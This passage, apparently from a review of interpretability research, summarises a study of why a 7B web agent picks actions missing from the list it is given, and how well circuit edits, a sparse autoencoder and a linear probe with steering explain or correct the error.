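In practice, language agents do messier tasks than maths problems and board games. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a common error on live websites. At each step, they gave a 7B model a list of the possible actions on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that didn't exist. The study shows what interpretability methods can explain about an existing model, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning changed, because it didn't compare the model with a version from before that training.

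They first looked for the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. Out of many combinations of components, the best edit fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The action list clearly influenced the choice, but they couldn't establish which of its properties led the model to invent an action. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history, so corrupting the list made little difference.

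Controlled comparisons are also much harder on the web than in a game. In noughts and crosses, Nagar and Tan could construct pairs of boards with different best moves. On live websites, valid and invented actions come from different pages, tasks and histories. When Aghzal and colleagues created pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after a single step. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help, because the features that best separated valid from invented actions had no clear connection with the error.

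A linear probe did better, distinguishing upcoming invented actions from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.80. It used only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction as the model began to name the page element corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for every action, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. A corrected action exists on the page but may still be the wrong thing to click.

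Both the probe and the correction became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list with the same information. All the probe's training examples had used JSON, so the probe could rely on that format without losing accuracy. Training it on several formats at once would show whether the model has a more general signal that an action is unavailable.
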